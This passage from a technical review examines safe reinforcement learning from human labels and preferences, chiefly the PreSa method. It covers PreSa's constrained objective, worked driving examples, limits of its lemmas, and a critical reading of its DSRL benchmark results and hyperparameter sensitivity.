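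TraCeS kept the average cost within the hidden limit of 25 on all 12 tasks, and it had a higher return than RLSF on six of the eight tasks where both ran. It is less reliable with poorer labels. With one label at the end of each run, it exceeded the limit on two of four tasks. When 5% of labels were wrong, its average cost on Hopper, a one-legged robot, rose from 18 to 34. Low and colleagues ran a small test with a human annotator, who judged whether a simulated robot fell over. After 100 labelled runs per training seed, TraCeS stayed upright in 67% of evaluation runs and RLSF in 50%. That gap could easily be chance, because there were only three seeds and the results varied widely between them.

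TraCeS and RLSF both collect new labels as the policy changes. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed dataset in which a supervisor stopped each unsafe run at its first violation. Its method trains a network to predict from the run so far whether it will end in a violation, and assigns each step a cost equal to the change in that prediction. A final correction makes the costs add up to the run's true label.

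Suppose the predictions in a four-step run are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, and the run ends safely. The third step gets a cost of 0.5 because the prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The last step gets a cost of −0.6, which brings the total for the run to zero. RLSF would add a cost every time a run visited a harmless state that looked dangerous, whereas here the costs of a safe run cancel out. Gelo and colleagues prove that redistributing costs this way does not change which policies stay within the budget, however poor the predictions are. The proof applies to undiscounted totals, because moving a cost to an earlier step changes a discounted sum.

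On simulated highway driving and a robot arm, their method cut violations roughly fivefold. It also outperformed a classifier, similar to RLSF's, that learned which states appear in unsafe runs. Return on the highway task did not fall significantly, but there were so few training runs that the test could have missed a moderate loss. The researchers also warn that the method learns statistical association rather than cause, so it can penalize a risky situation without identifying the action that led to it. RLSF has the same limitation in the case of the fast lane.

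Comparisons can supply some of the information that labels lack. Li and colleagues combine labels with judgements about which of two trajectories is safer, and push the predicted cost of unsafe trajectories well above the limit so that the model doesn't underestimate rare disasters. On Goal this gave a return of 23.4 at a cost of 18.5, almost the same as training on true costs. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) learns from comparisons of which segment is safer, and uses yes-or-no labels on whole trajectories only for calibration. Gong and colleagues train the policy directly on preferences and safety labels, without a cost model, so they don't need to assign costs to individual steps.

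## PreSa: one constrained objective for preferences and labels

RLSF and its successors first estimate a cost for each step, then train a policy on those costs. PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), Gong and colleagues' method, trains the policy on people's judgements without a reward or cost model, because errors in such models can accumulate over a long run. It learns offline from a fixed dataset of segment pairs. Each pair has a task preference and two safety labels. Unlike Safe RLHF, PreSa needs no harm rankings. The full paper dates from December 2025, and Gong and colleagues presented a three-page version at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents.

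PreSa first trains a reference policy to imitate all the segments in the dataset, both safe and unsafe. It then adjusts a copy of that policy to fit the preferences, subject to a constraint built from the safety labels.

### Preferences as judgements of regret

Most preference methods assume that people compare the total reward collected in two segments. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contrastive Preference Learning* that this assumption fails when the only reward comes at the destination. Two segments that end before the destination have equal totals, even if the car drove towards it in one and away from it in the other.

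*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed that people compare *regret* instead, which is how far the choices in a segment fall short of the best ones available. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two assumptions agree if both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), regret predicts real people's preferences better.

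Regret is the advantage $A^*$ with its sign reversed, added up over the segment. Write $\mathrm{sigm}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the logistic function, since $\sigma$ now stands for a segment. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \mathrm{sigm}\Big( \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t) \Big).$$

The advantage is unknown, but as the first section explained, it equals $\alpha \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. (This is the one-shot closed form again, with the reward replaced by the reward plus everything the optimal policy can expect afterwards.) Now let

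$$\ell_\theta(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \big[ \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t) \big]$$

be the summed log-probability ratios of a segment. Putting the policy's own ratios in place of the unknown advantages gives a loss that trains the policy directly:

$$L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ -\log \mathrm{sigm}\big( \alpha\,\ell_\theta(\sigma^+) - \alpha\,\ell_\theta(\sigma^-) \big) \Big].$$

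Suppose a preferred segment has 64 steps and each of the segment's actions is 10% more likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy. Then $\ell_\theta = 64 \ln 1.1 \approx 6.1$. If the other segment's actions are equally likely under both policies and $\alpha = 0.2$, the value PreSa uses, the modeled probability of the evaluator's choice is 0.77. When both segments are a single step from the same state, the loss equals the DPO loss.

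Hejna and colleagues prove that this method recovers the optimal policy, given unlimited preferences that follow regret. With one comparison per pair of segments, it beat earlier methods on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks. The preferences for those tasks were computed from regret, so they were guaranteed to fit the assumption. Results with real human preferences were mixed. On one dataset for a hopping robot, the method scored 109, compared with 89 for a method that learns a reward first, but on one for a walking robot it scored 48, compared with 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking preferences don't follow regret, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance.

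*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) also objects to the derivation itself, arguing that this kind of learning treats all the data as if the optimal policy had produced it. If one run went worse than another because the recorded driver was poor, the learner attributes the difference to chance. The paper's remedy is to account for which policy produced each segment, which PreSa does not do.

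### A safety score borrowed from KTO

The safety half of PreSa adapts a method for language models from *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. People compare an outcome with a reference point, are less sensitive to differences further from it, and typically weigh a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. *KTO* defines a family of *human-aware losses*, which take the implied reward of a response, subtract a reference point and pass the difference through a function that never decreases. The paper proves that DPO belongs to this family, with the rejected response as its reference point.

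Their own method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs no pairs. Each response has only a label, desirable or undesirable, and training maximises the average of

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \mathrm{sigm}\big( \beta (r - z_0) \big) & \text{if desirable},\\ \lambda_U\, \mathrm{sigm}\big( \beta (z_0 - r) \big) & \text{if undesirable}, \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the response's log-probability ratio. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained and the reference policy, which is the average of $r$ over the policy's own responses. If the model makes desirable responses likelier in some crude way that also raises everything else it tends to write, $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it still did so after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples.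 This is good evidence that yes-or-no labels can train a policy directly, though the labels concerned general quality and not safety.

Gong and colleagues replace the response with a segment. The segment's score is $\psi_\theta(\sigma) = \beta\,\ell_\theta(\sigma)$, the same sum that appears in the preference loss but with its own scale $\beta$. The reference point $z$ is the average score of all segments in the dataset, and the segment's utility is $u = \psi_\theta - z$. With $y = +1$ for safe and $-1$ for unsafe, the safety loss is

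$$L_{\text{safety}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ w(y)\,\big( 1 - \mathrm{sigm}\big( y\,(\psi_\theta(\sigma) - z) \big) \big) \Big].$$

Lowering this loss makes the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe segments less likely. As in KTO, the gradient computation treats $z$ as a constant.

The class weights $w(+1) = \lambda_s$ and $w(-1) = \lambda_u$ compensate for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe segments. If there are $n_s$ safe and $n_u$ unsafe segments, the weights satisfy

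$$\frac{\lambda_s n_s}{\lambda_u n_u} = \eta.$$

For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a ratio between 1 and 1.5, or below 1 when avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic text. PreSa uses 0.1 on BulletGym and 2 on SafetyGym, two suites of simulated tasks. A ratio of 2 gives safe segments twice the total weight of unsafe ones, the reverse of loss aversion.

The link to prospect theory is therefore fairly loose, and the method is easier to understand as classification. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that KTO, applied to a yes-or-no classifier, is a variant of logistic regression. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) explicitly trains a language model as a classifier of good and bad responses, with the log-probability ratio as its score. As *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026)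 describes it, this method also subtracts the average implied reward of good and bad samples, which is close to PreSa's reference point. In the 2024 experiments, subtracting this average clearly improved on plain classification and sometimes beat DPO. KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on one dataset, so PreSa may well be right to use a different reference point from KTO's.

### The constraint and its multiplier

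Gong and colleagues could have added the safety loss to the preference loss with a fixed weight. They turn it into a constraint instead, by interpreting the logistic term as the probability that the policy assigns the correct label to a segment:

$$p_\theta(y|\sigma) = \mathrm{sigm}\big( y\,(\psi_\theta(\sigma) - z) \big).$$

A safe segment with an above-average score has a label probability over one half, as does an unsafe segment with a below-average score. PreSa then solves

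$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar p(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[ p_\theta(y|\sigma) \big] \ge \delta,$$

with $\delta$ set to 0.95 for BulletGym and 0.9 for SafetyGym. No cost or cost budget appears anywhere. The budget enters only through the evaluator, who decides which segments to call safe.

A multiplier $\nu \ge 0$ moves the constraint into the objective, $L_{\text{pref}} + \nu(\delta - \bar p)$, and training alternates between two updates:

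$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \epsilon_\theta \nabla_\theta \big[ L_{\text{pref}}(\theta_k) - \nu_k\, \bar p(\theta_k) \big], \qquad \nu_{k+1} = \big[ \nu_k + \epsilon_\nu \big( \delta - \bar p(\theta_k) \big) \big]_+ .$$

At the start, the trained policy equals the reference, so every score is zero and every label probability is 0.5. With BulletGym's $\delta$ and its multiplier learning rate of 0.005, $\nu$ rises by about 0.002 per step at first. It stops rising once the average label probability reaches 0.95.

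The gradient shows how the two kinds of feedback compete. The preference loss raises $\ell_\theta$ for the preferred segment of a pair and lowers it for the other, with strength $\alpha(1-P)$, where $P$ is the modelled probability of the evaluator's choice. The constraint raises or lowers $\ell_\theta$ according to the label, with strength $\nu\beta\,p(1-p)$. If the preferred segment is unsafe, the two push in opposite directions. Under BulletGym's settings, and leaving class weights aside, the label outweighs the preference at the start once $\nu$ exceeds 0.8. (There are two segments to each pair, so each segment counts half as much in its average.)

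Worryingly, the factor $p(1-p)$ weakens the constraint on unsafe segments that the policy strongly favours. The factor is largest, at 0.25, for a segment with an average score. For an unsafe segment with a utility of 6, it is only 0.0025, so the constraint pushes that segment down with 1% of its maximum strength. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO has the same property and consider it useful with noisy feedback, since an example that looks badly wrong may just be mislabelled. They also warn that KTO may ignore examples that are hard but necessary. In PreSa, those could include the unsafe behaviours that the policy is most inclined to choose.

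PreSa turns off discounting by setting $\gamma = 1$, so every action in a segment gets the same weight in the update. PreSa therefore needs no step costs, but it still has the credit assignment problem. Like RLSF, it applies a segment's label to every step, including the good steering that ended a skid, and relies on other segments to cancel the errors.

When Gong and colleagues put the class weights back into the objective, the constraint applies to a weighted average of label probabilities. With $\eta = 0.1$, safe segments together carry only 9% of the weight, so the weighted average can reach 0.95 even if the average label probability on safe segments is 0.45. With $\eta = 2$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the constraint is more lenient on unsafe segments instead, and can be met even if their average is 0.70.

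### The three driving behaviours

The driver from the first section can choose A (fast, unsafe), B (steady, safe) or C (very slow, safe), with costs of 4, 1 and 0. The budget is 2. In this example, the reference policy is uniform, $\beta = 1$, the dataset has equal numbers of each behaviour, and there are no class weights. Each behaviour's score is then the logarithm of three times its probability.

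For a policy that plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.02, 0.78 and 0.20, the scores are −2.81, 0.85 and −0.51. The reference point is their average, −0.82, and subtracting it from each score gives utilities of −1.99, 1.67 and 0.31. A is unsafe, so its label probability is $\mathrm{sigm}(1.99) = 0.88$. The label probabilities of B and C are $\mathrm{sigm}(1.67) = 0.84$ and $\mathrm{sigm}(0.31) = 0.58$. The average of the three label probabilities is 0.767, well below 0.95. The table compares this policy with three others.

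| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected cost | Expected reward | Label probability of A, B, C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform reference | 1.67 | 5.67 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.02, 0.78, 0.20 | 0.86 | 5.08 | 0.88, 0.84, 0.58 | 0.767 |
| 0.0001, 0.7999, 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.00 | 1.00, 0.97, 0.89 | 0.951 |
| 0.0001, 0.9989, 0.001 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.98, 1.00, 0.18 | 0.717 |

All four policies are within the cost budget, but only the third meets $\delta = 0.95$. The second policy chooses A on one trip in 50, and the third on one in 10,000. This difference hardly changes the expected cost, but it determines whether the policy meets the constraint. $\delta$ therefore acts differently from a cost budget. A limit on average cost would allow A on a third of trips, while PreSa's constraint is closer to SafeDPO's rule of never choosing A.

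The last row shows a different problem. This policy plays B almost every time, so it is safe and earns the highest reward in the table. It fails the constraint because it hardly ever plays C, which is also safe, and PreSa counts a low score for a safe behaviour as a labelling error. The constraint therefore requires the policy to avoid unsafe behaviours and to keep choosing safe ones, even those that do the task badly.

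That requirement affects which policy PreSa's full objective selects. Suppose the evaluator compares all three pairs equally often and prefers the behaviour with the higher reward, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities given earlier. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the best policy plays B 59% of the time, C 41% and A about 0.02%, for a reward of 3.9. A policy that plays C 1% of the time could also meet the constraint, but it would have to play A only about once in 1.9 million trips. The preference loss penalises such a low probability of A because it still includes all the comparisons in which the evaluator preferred A, whereas SafeDPO reverses those pairs. Playing C more often raises the average label probability with a smaller increase in the preference loss.

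In this example, the constraint would have no solution at $\delta = 0.95$ if the reference point were KTO's KL divergence instead of the dataset average. The KL divergence is the policy's own average score, so the behaviours the policy chooses can't all score well above it, and no policy here could get above about 0.67.

PreSa's average has its own weakness when one class is much larger than the other. If four fifths of the segments are unsafe, the average lies close to their scores, so the gap between safe and unsafe scores has to be about 15 for an unsafe segment to reach a label probability of 0.95, compared with 6 when the classes are equal in size.

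### Every segment or the average

Gong and colleagues first define the feasible policies as those with $p_\theta(y|\sigma) \ge \delta$ for every segment $\sigma$, but their optimisation problem constrains only the average of this probability. The third policy in the table shows the difference, since its average is 0.951 but the label probability of C is only 0.89. To raise C's label probability to 0.95 while keeping B and C in the same proportions, the policy would have to reduce A from one trip in 10,000 to about seven in a million.

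In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues also replaced a constraint on every response with one on the average, which lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones. PreSa is less exposed to this problem because a label probability can't exceed 1. If the unweighted average is at least 0.95, at most 10% of segments can have a label probability below one half. Class weights loosen that limit. With SafetyGym's settings, up to 60% of the unsafe segments could have a label probability of only one half, provided all the others have one of 1.

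A high $\delta$ also assumes accurate labels. If 10% of labels are wrong at random and the scores don't distinguish the mislabelled segments, the average label probability can't exceed 0.9. A target of 0.95 then can't be met, and $\nu$ keeps rising until the labels outweigh the preferences. Worse, a large network might still reach the target by memorising the wrong labels.

The theorem that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap also doesn't guarantee that the multiplier leads to the best feasible policy. The theorem concerns expected rewards and costs, which are weighted averages of the individual policies' values when an agent randomises between policies. Label probabilities don't average this way because they depend on the logarithm of the policy.

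### What the two lemmas prove

The first lemma is meant to justify the score. It states that a segment's utility equals its log-probability under the policy, minus the reference point, plus constants:

$$u(\sigma;\pi) = \log p(\sigma;\pi) - z + \text{constants}.$$

One of these constants is the segment's log-probability under the reference policy. That term doesn't change during training, so raising a given segment's utility does make that segment more likely, as the lemma states. But the term differs between segments, and the constraint depends on comparing them. Suppose the reference policy plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the trained policy plays them with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A is still the most likely behaviour, and the expected cost is 2.7, which is over budget. Yet A has the lowest score of the three and falls below the reference point, as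 an unsafe behaviour should. The score measures how much a behaviour's probability has changed relative to the reference policy, so a behaviour can score low and still be likely.

The second lemma addresses generalisation from the sample. Let $\hat F$ be the average label probability on $N$ segments and $F$ its expected value on new segments from the same source. With probability at least $1-\tau$, every policy in the class satisfies

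$$|F - \hat F| \le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}},$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the class of policies can fit random labels. With 20,000 segments and $\tau = 0.05$, the last term is only 0.01. The lemma leaves the first term as a symbol, and for a neural network that adds up ratios over many steps it could be large.

$F$ and $\hat F$ both measure how well the trained policy's scores classify segments from other policies as safe or unsafe. Safety in deployment depends on what the trained policy does when it drives, which neither quantity measures. Gong and colleagues therefore can't conclude, as they do, that a policy that is safe on the dataset will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed.

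The two can differ greatly over many steps. Suppose a driver chooses "fast" or "slow" at each of 64 steps, each fast step costs 1, and the budget is 16. Half the segments in the dataset are fast throughout and labelled unsafe, and the other half are slow throughout and labelled safe. If the state carries no information about the type of segment, a policy that imitates the data drives fast half the time.

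If the trained policy drives fast on 47.7% of steps, each fast action is only slightly less likely than before, but over 64 steps the small differences add up to a gap of 5.9 between the two kinds of segment. With $\beta = 1$, every segment has a label probability of 0.95. This policy meets even the stricter version of the constraint, and testing it on new segments from the same source would give exactly the same result. But its expected cost is 30.5, nearly twice the budget. With $\beta = 0.2$, the policy would have to reduce fast driving to 39% of steps, and its expected cost would still be about 25.

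Another problem is that a policy can favour behaviours missing from the data without changing the preference loss, as Hejna and colleagues show. If a dataset compares only the first two of three actions and each wins half the time, a policy that takes each of them with probability 0.5 has the same loss as one that takes each with probability 0.1 and the unseen third action with probability 0.8. PreSa's constraint has the same problem, because subtracting the average score cancels any change that affects all the recorded behaviours equally. If the driver had a fourth behaviour with a cost of 10 that was missing from the data, a policy could choose it on 90% of trips and divide the rest as in the third row of the table. Its average label probability would still be 0.951, but its expected cost would be about 9.

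Hejna and colleagues fix this by giving the rejected segment less weight in the loss, which favours policies that keep their probability on recorded actions. PreSa's loss, as written, doesn't include this weighting, so PreSa relies on starting from the imitation policy.

Theory about the deployed policy needs a term for how well the data cover that policy's behaviour. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) analyses preferences over whole trajectories and bounds the error in a policy's estimated return by $\sqrt{H\,C(\pi)\,V}$. Here $H$ is the number of steps, $V$ is the variance of the learned reward's error on the data, and $C(\pi)$ is a coverage coefficient that grows as the policy moves into poorly covered states and actions. With $H = 64$ and $V = 0.01$, the bound is 0.8 if $C(\pi) = 1$ and 8 if $C(\pi) = 100$. PreSa's second lemma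 has no counterpart to $C(\pi)$. *Certified Safety Curation* uses labels on randomly drawn trajectories for a statistical test on the dataset, and separately judges a policy by its expected cost.

The controllers in PreSa's experiments can't shift probability to an unseen action quite so freely, because they use a bell curve of fixed width around one preferred action $\mu(s)$. The log-probability of an action is $-|\mu(s) - a|^2$, up to a constant. For a one-dimensional action such as steering, and with the reference policy's preferred action written as $m(s)$, the log-probability ratio is

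$$2a\,(\mu - m) - \mu^2 + m^2,$$

which is a straight line in $a$. Within a single state, the score can therefore only rank actions from one end of the range to the other.

This form can push the policy beyond the safe data. If safe segments steer at 0.4 throughout and unsafe ones at 0.6, in the same state and in equal numbers, a policy that started at 0.5 has to move to 0.27 to reach a label probability of 0.95 over 64 steps with $\beta = 1$. That is further than any safe segment in the data. The form also has trouble when steering hard left and hard right are equally common and both unsafe, while going straight is safe. A straight line can't separate safe from unsafe steering in that case, and any change that raises the label probability on one side lowers it on the other, so the average stays at 0.5. In practice, a car that steers left soon reaches different states from one that steers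 right, and the network can use those states to tell the segments apart.

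## What the PreSa experiments found

PreSa's second lemma covers how well a policy's scores classify recorded segments, but finding out how the policy acts requires running it. Gong and colleagues ran it on 38 simulated tasks with scripted feedback and on two driving tasks with human judges.

### Simulated judgements on 38 tasks

The 38 tasks come from DSRL, a benchmark for offline learning introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). DSRL contains more than 75,000 recorded trajectories, with the true reward and cost of every step. In the 21 SafetyGym tasks, robots move among hazards or run under a speed limit. The eight BulletGym tasks are similar but have shorter episodes. The other nine use MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which collisions, leaving the road and speeding count as cost.

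For each task, Gong and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of segments and marked the one with the higher total reward in each pair as preferred. PreSa's derivation assumes that people compare regret, but Gong and colleagues argue that reward is an acceptable substitute because the advantage is a reshaped version of the reward that leads to the same optimal policy. Although the optimal policy is the same, comparing reward and comparing regret can favor different segments, because a segment's total advantage also depends on how good its first and last states are.

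The safety labels come from the cost budget, scaled down to the length of a segment. On AntCircle, for example, a run lasts 500 steps and the tightest budget is 10, so a 64-step segment counts as safe if its cost is at most $10 \times 64/500 = 1.28$, which allows one unsafe step. This makes the labels stricter than the budget. A run whose segments are all labeled safe stays within the budget, but many runs within the budget contain segments labeled unsafe. If a robot goes out of bounds for five steps in a row and at no other time, it uses half its budget, but every segment that contains two or more of those steps is labeled unsafe.

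Gong and colleagues trained every method with three random seeds at each of three budgets (10, 20 and 40 in BulletGym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGym). They report average normalised cost, where up to 1 counts as safe, and average normalised reward, where 0 matches the worst recorded trajectory and 1 matches the best. The best trajectory may be unsafe, so a safe policy often can't get near a reward of 1.

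Averaging over budgets hides some violations. On DroneCircle, PreSa's normalised cost was 1.34 at the tightest budget, 0.55 at the middle one and 0.29 at the loosest. The average is 0.72, so the task counts as safe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also uses DSRL, but with tighter budgets of 10 for SafetyGym and 5 for the other two suites.

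### The baselines

Three of the methods that Gong and colleagues compared with PreSa learn from the simulated feedback:

- Adapted Safe RLHF fits reward and cost models to the feedback, as Dai and colleagues did for chatbots, and then trains a policy on their outputs with an offline method called the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT).
- Safe-segment imitation copies the actions in segments labelled safe and ignores everything else.
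- Binary Alignment merges the two judgements into one label, which is positive only if a segment is both safe and preferred, and trains on that label with PreSa's safety loss alone.

The other three learn from the benchmark's own records. One imitates every trajectory, one imitates only the trajectories whose true total cost is within the budget, and the third is CDT with the true rewards and costs. The table gives the average reward and normalised cost in each suite, and the number of tasks with an average cost below 1.

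| Method | SafetyGym | BulletGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PreSa | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 31 of 38 |
| Adapted Safe RLHF | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 11 |
| Safe-segment imitation | 0.38 / 1.34 | 0.53 / 2.11 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 21 |
| Binary Alignment | 0.03 / 1.22 | 0.23 / 1.27 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 28 |
| Imitation of all trajectories | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 |
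| Imitation of safe trajectories | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT, true rewards and costs | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |

(Adapted Safe RLHF reaches 12 if one counts a MetaDrive task on which its cost was 1.0 after rounding.)

PreSa starts from a policy that imitates the whole dataset, so the row for all trajectories shows roughly where it began. In BulletGym, it reduced the cost by about three quarters and the reward by about a third. Among the methods that learn from the simulated feedback, PreSa met the cost limit on the most tasks. Binary Alignment met it on nearly as many, but mostly with policies that hardly do the task.

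In their conference abstract, Gong and colleagues write that PreSa also earns higher rewards than the other methods that learn from feedback. This is true only if one excludes unsafe policies, because adapted Safe RLHF has a higher average reward than PreSa in all three suites. On the ten tasks where both methods met the limit, neither consistently earned higher rewards.

The main results table of the full paper is more favourable to PreSa than the complete results. It covers 17 of the 38 tasks and gives PreSa's average cost in SafetyGym as 0.78, well within the limit, although the ten rows behind that figure average 0.89. The average over all 21 SafetyGym tasks is 1.23. PreSa met the limit on about the same share of the omitted tasks as of those shown, but where it exceeded the limit, it did so by more, with costs of 5.89 and 4.11 on two running-robot tasks and 2.86 on a car task. In BulletGym,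 the average rises from 0.29 on the four tasks shown to 0.81 on all eight, mainly because of AntCircle, where the cost was 3.78.

### Imitating safe runs does about as well

Gong and colleagues stress that PreSa matches methods that have the true rewards and costs, although human feedback carries much less information. But imitating safe trajectories uses no rewards, and it uses the true costs only to decide whether each run was within budget, so one correct yes-or-no label per run would be enough. BallCircle has 886 recorded runs, so that method needs 886 labels, while PreSa used 20,000 labels and 10,000 preferences. PreSa's segments, at 64 steps each, add up to about seven times the length of the BallCircle dataset.

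With that simpler information, imitation of safe runs met the limit on as many tasks as PreSa did. It also earned more reward on average in SafetyGym and BulletGym, even though PreSa also learned from preferences about reward. In MetaDrive, however, PreSa earned more reward on seven of the eight tasks where both methods were safe.

The way the data were collected may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues collected the SafetyGym and BulletGym trajectories by training strong constrained reinforcement learning algorithms at many budgets, so the safe runs already score well on the task and imitating them is hard to beat. For MetaDrive, they used a rule-based driver with varying aggressiveness. Its safe runs probably often come from timid driving, which leaves more room for preferences to improve the policy.

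The successful baseline's use of whole trajectories also matters. Imitating safe segments gave an average cost of 2.11 in BulletGym, compared with 0.82 for imitating safe trajectories, although the segment labels are stricter. A plausible reason is that a safe segment can still lead to a violation. If a drone accelerates towards a boundary but crosses it just after the segment ends, the segment is labelled safe, and a policy that copies the acceleration will cross the boundary too. PreSa learns from the same labels but also trains the policy to avoid the unsafe segments in which the crossing happens.

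### Why adapted Safe RLHF goes over the limit

The main argument for PreSa is that errors in learned reward and cost models accumulate over a long run. The results for adapted Safe RLHF are consistent with this, but they are partly due to weaknesses in CDT itself.

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes CDT, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained to predict the next action in a recorded run. Its input includes recent states and actions, along with two targets: the reward still to be collected and the cost still to be incurred in the run. To use CDT, one sets the cost target to the budget and the reward target to a high value. After each step, one subtracts that step's reward and cost from the targets.

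The policy therefore needs cost values even while it acts. If these came from a learned cost model that registered only half the true cost, a policy with a budget of 10 would act as if it had 5 left when it had none. Liu and colleagues point out that other offline methods that estimate costs are just as sensitive to such errors.

Even with correct readings, CDT uses the budget as a target rather than an upper limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this kind of training encourages a model to match both targets, whereas the task is to maximise one quantity and limit the other. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured the costs of trained CDT policies and found that they don't always match the target.

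In the table, CDT exceeded the cost limit on 17 tasks with true rewards and costs, and on 27 with learned models. Of those 27 violations, 15 were small, with costs between 1 and 1.5. The experiment gives some evidence that learned models lead to more violations, but it tests them with only one policy optimiser, which tends to exceed the limit even with true rewards and costs. A more cautious optimiser might do much better with the same models.

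Gong and colleagues also ran a version of adapted Safe RLHF whose cost model learned only from labels. This implies that the main version also learned from harm rankings, as in the original method, and so had more information than PreSa. Dropping the rankings lowered the cost slightly on BallRun, from 1.65 to 1.52, but raised it on DroneCircle from 0.87 to 1.19, with the same reward. The comparison tests fairly directly whether harm rankings help a cost model, but it is inconclusive because it covers only two tasks, with opposite results.

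### Trading reward for safety

PreSa's main control is $\delta$, the average label probability that the constraint demands. Gong and colleagues varied it on the eight BulletGym tasks:

| $\delta$ | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.51 | 2.54 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 0.47 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.88 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.46 | 1.68 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 7 |

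A higher $\delta$ gives safer policies with lower reward, as intended. Most of the safety gain comes at the last step, from 0.85 to 0.95. Two tasks account for more than two thirds of it: DroneRun's cost falls from 2.63 to 0.33 and AntRun's from 3.15 to 0.63. On some tasks, therefore, safety improves abruptly rather than gradually as $\delta$ rises.

Changing the budget had little effect. In DroneCircle, the normalised costs at budgets of 10, 20 and 40 correspond to actual costs of 13.4, 11.0 and 11.6. PreSa therefore exceeded the smallest budget but used less than a third of the largest, and its reward was practically the same each time. This is because raising the budget from 10 to 40 changed only about 1,100 of DroneCircle's 20,000 labels, so PreSa trained on nearly the same data. In BallCircle, the same increase changed about 4,600 labels and the reward doubled from 0.14 to 0.29, though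 the policy's cost was still only 8% of the largest budget.

This fits the argument that PreSa's constraint resembles a ban on unsafe segments more than a limit on average cost. Such a constraint works well if the evaluator wants every segment to be safe, but it sacrifices reward if the evaluator would accept any average cost up to the limit.

### Sensitivity to the settings

In BulletGym, PreSa's average cost varied substantially with $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the scales in the preference loss and the safety score, although Gong and colleagues describe the method as robust to both. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the value they chose, the average cost was 0.81. At 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, it was 1.26, 2.12 and 1.35. Lowering $\beta$ from its default of 1 to 0.75 raised the average cost to 1.88, and even lower values gave about 1.2.

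The effects aren't smooth either. On BallRun, the cost was about 0.1 at three of the four values of $\alpha$ but 2.8 at $\alpha = 0.6$, and it jumped similarly at one value of $\beta$. This looks more like training occasionally failing than like the preference loss gradually coming to dominate.

PreSa's sensitivity to its settings is clearest in DroneRun, where its cost is 0.33 with the defaults but between 1.85 and 3.41 in the 13 variations that change one of $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\delta$ or $\eta$. A user with only a fixed dataset could not tell which setting was safe without running the policy, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

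The balance $\eta$ between safe and unsafe segments matters even more. PreSa uses 0.1 in BulletGym, which gives unsafe segments ten times the total weight of safe ones. At that value, the average reward was 0.41 and the average cost was 0.81. At 1 they were 0.26 and 2.42, and at 5 they were 0.12 and 2.83. So giving more weight to safe segments made the policies less safe and lowered their reward. But PreSa uses a value of 2 in SafetyGym, so the right balance apparently varies between suites.

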